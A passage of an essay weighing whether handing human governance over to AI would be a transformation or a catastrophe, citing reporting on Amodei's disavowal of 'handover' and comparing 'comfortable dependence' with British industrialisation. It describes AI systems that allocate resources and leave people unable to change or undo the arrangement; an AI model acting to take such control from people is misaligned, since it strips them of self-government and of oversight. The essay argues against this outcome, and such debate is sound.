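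This answers Alexander directly, because it would apply even if AI governed better. But governing is hard to separate from doing tasks, and Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two questions apart. Drafting a law, assessing a benefit claim and advising a minister are all tasks, and a government that automated enough of them might leave its ministers with little to decide. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei himself described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if the AI's standard derives from human values.

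Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The accusation is fair with regard to products, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised, so none of them can prove its opposition to handover by pointing to its products. They also have an obvious commercial reason to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only a week before.

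Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is the impression of someone who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The executives' public statements do show that none of those quoted wants to be seen defending handover. The people who do defend it argue mainly that it may be the least bad option left.

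### Five questions

Whether a great change is also a catastrophe depends on what happens to people, and the comparisons and proposals above depend on the answers to five questions about that. British industrialisation is a useful check on those questions because most people regard it as a transformation.

| Question | British industrialisation, 1780–1900 | Comfortable dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do those alive survive and live well? | Most survived, but many lived badly for decades | Yes |
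| Did they agree? | Mostly not | The case leaves this open |
| Can it be undone? | The technology hardly, the terms of work largely | No |
| Who gains? | Owners first, most workers' descendants later | Everyone in comfort, but only the rulers in power |
| What of value ends for good? | Trades, customs and ways of village life | People's part in deciding their own future |

Industrialisation does badly on agreement, since only a few per cent of people in Britain could vote before 1832, and badly on welfare for two generations. It counts as a transformation mainly because people could change its terms. They formed unions, won the vote and passed laws on working hours and child labour, and eventually they shared in the gains. If the conditions of 1830 had become permanent, it would be reasonable to call them a catastrophe.

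Under comfortable dependence, by contrast, people have enough to eat but cannot change the terms of the arrangement. If it starts out good and never gets worse, someone who cares only about welfare will call it a transformation, and possibly a splendid one. That judgment relies on the arrangement staying good, which we assume in the test case but which real people would have no guarantee of.

Others think that having a say matters in itself. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain, gave his newspaper the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Many people have risked prison or death for the same preference, so it would be strange to leave it out of an account of their well-being. But not everyone shares it. In 1995 voters in Bermuda, a British territory, rejected independence by nearly three to one.

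Bermudians still elect their own parliament, though, and can hold another referendum. If people in comfortable dependence had likewise agreed to it and could vote to end it, "transformation" would be the better word. The objection becomes serious if they never agreed. If they also have no way back, they and everyone born after them have lost something that many people value more than comfort. For anyone who gives self-government substantial weight, that loss is a catastrophe, even if all those lives are pleasant.
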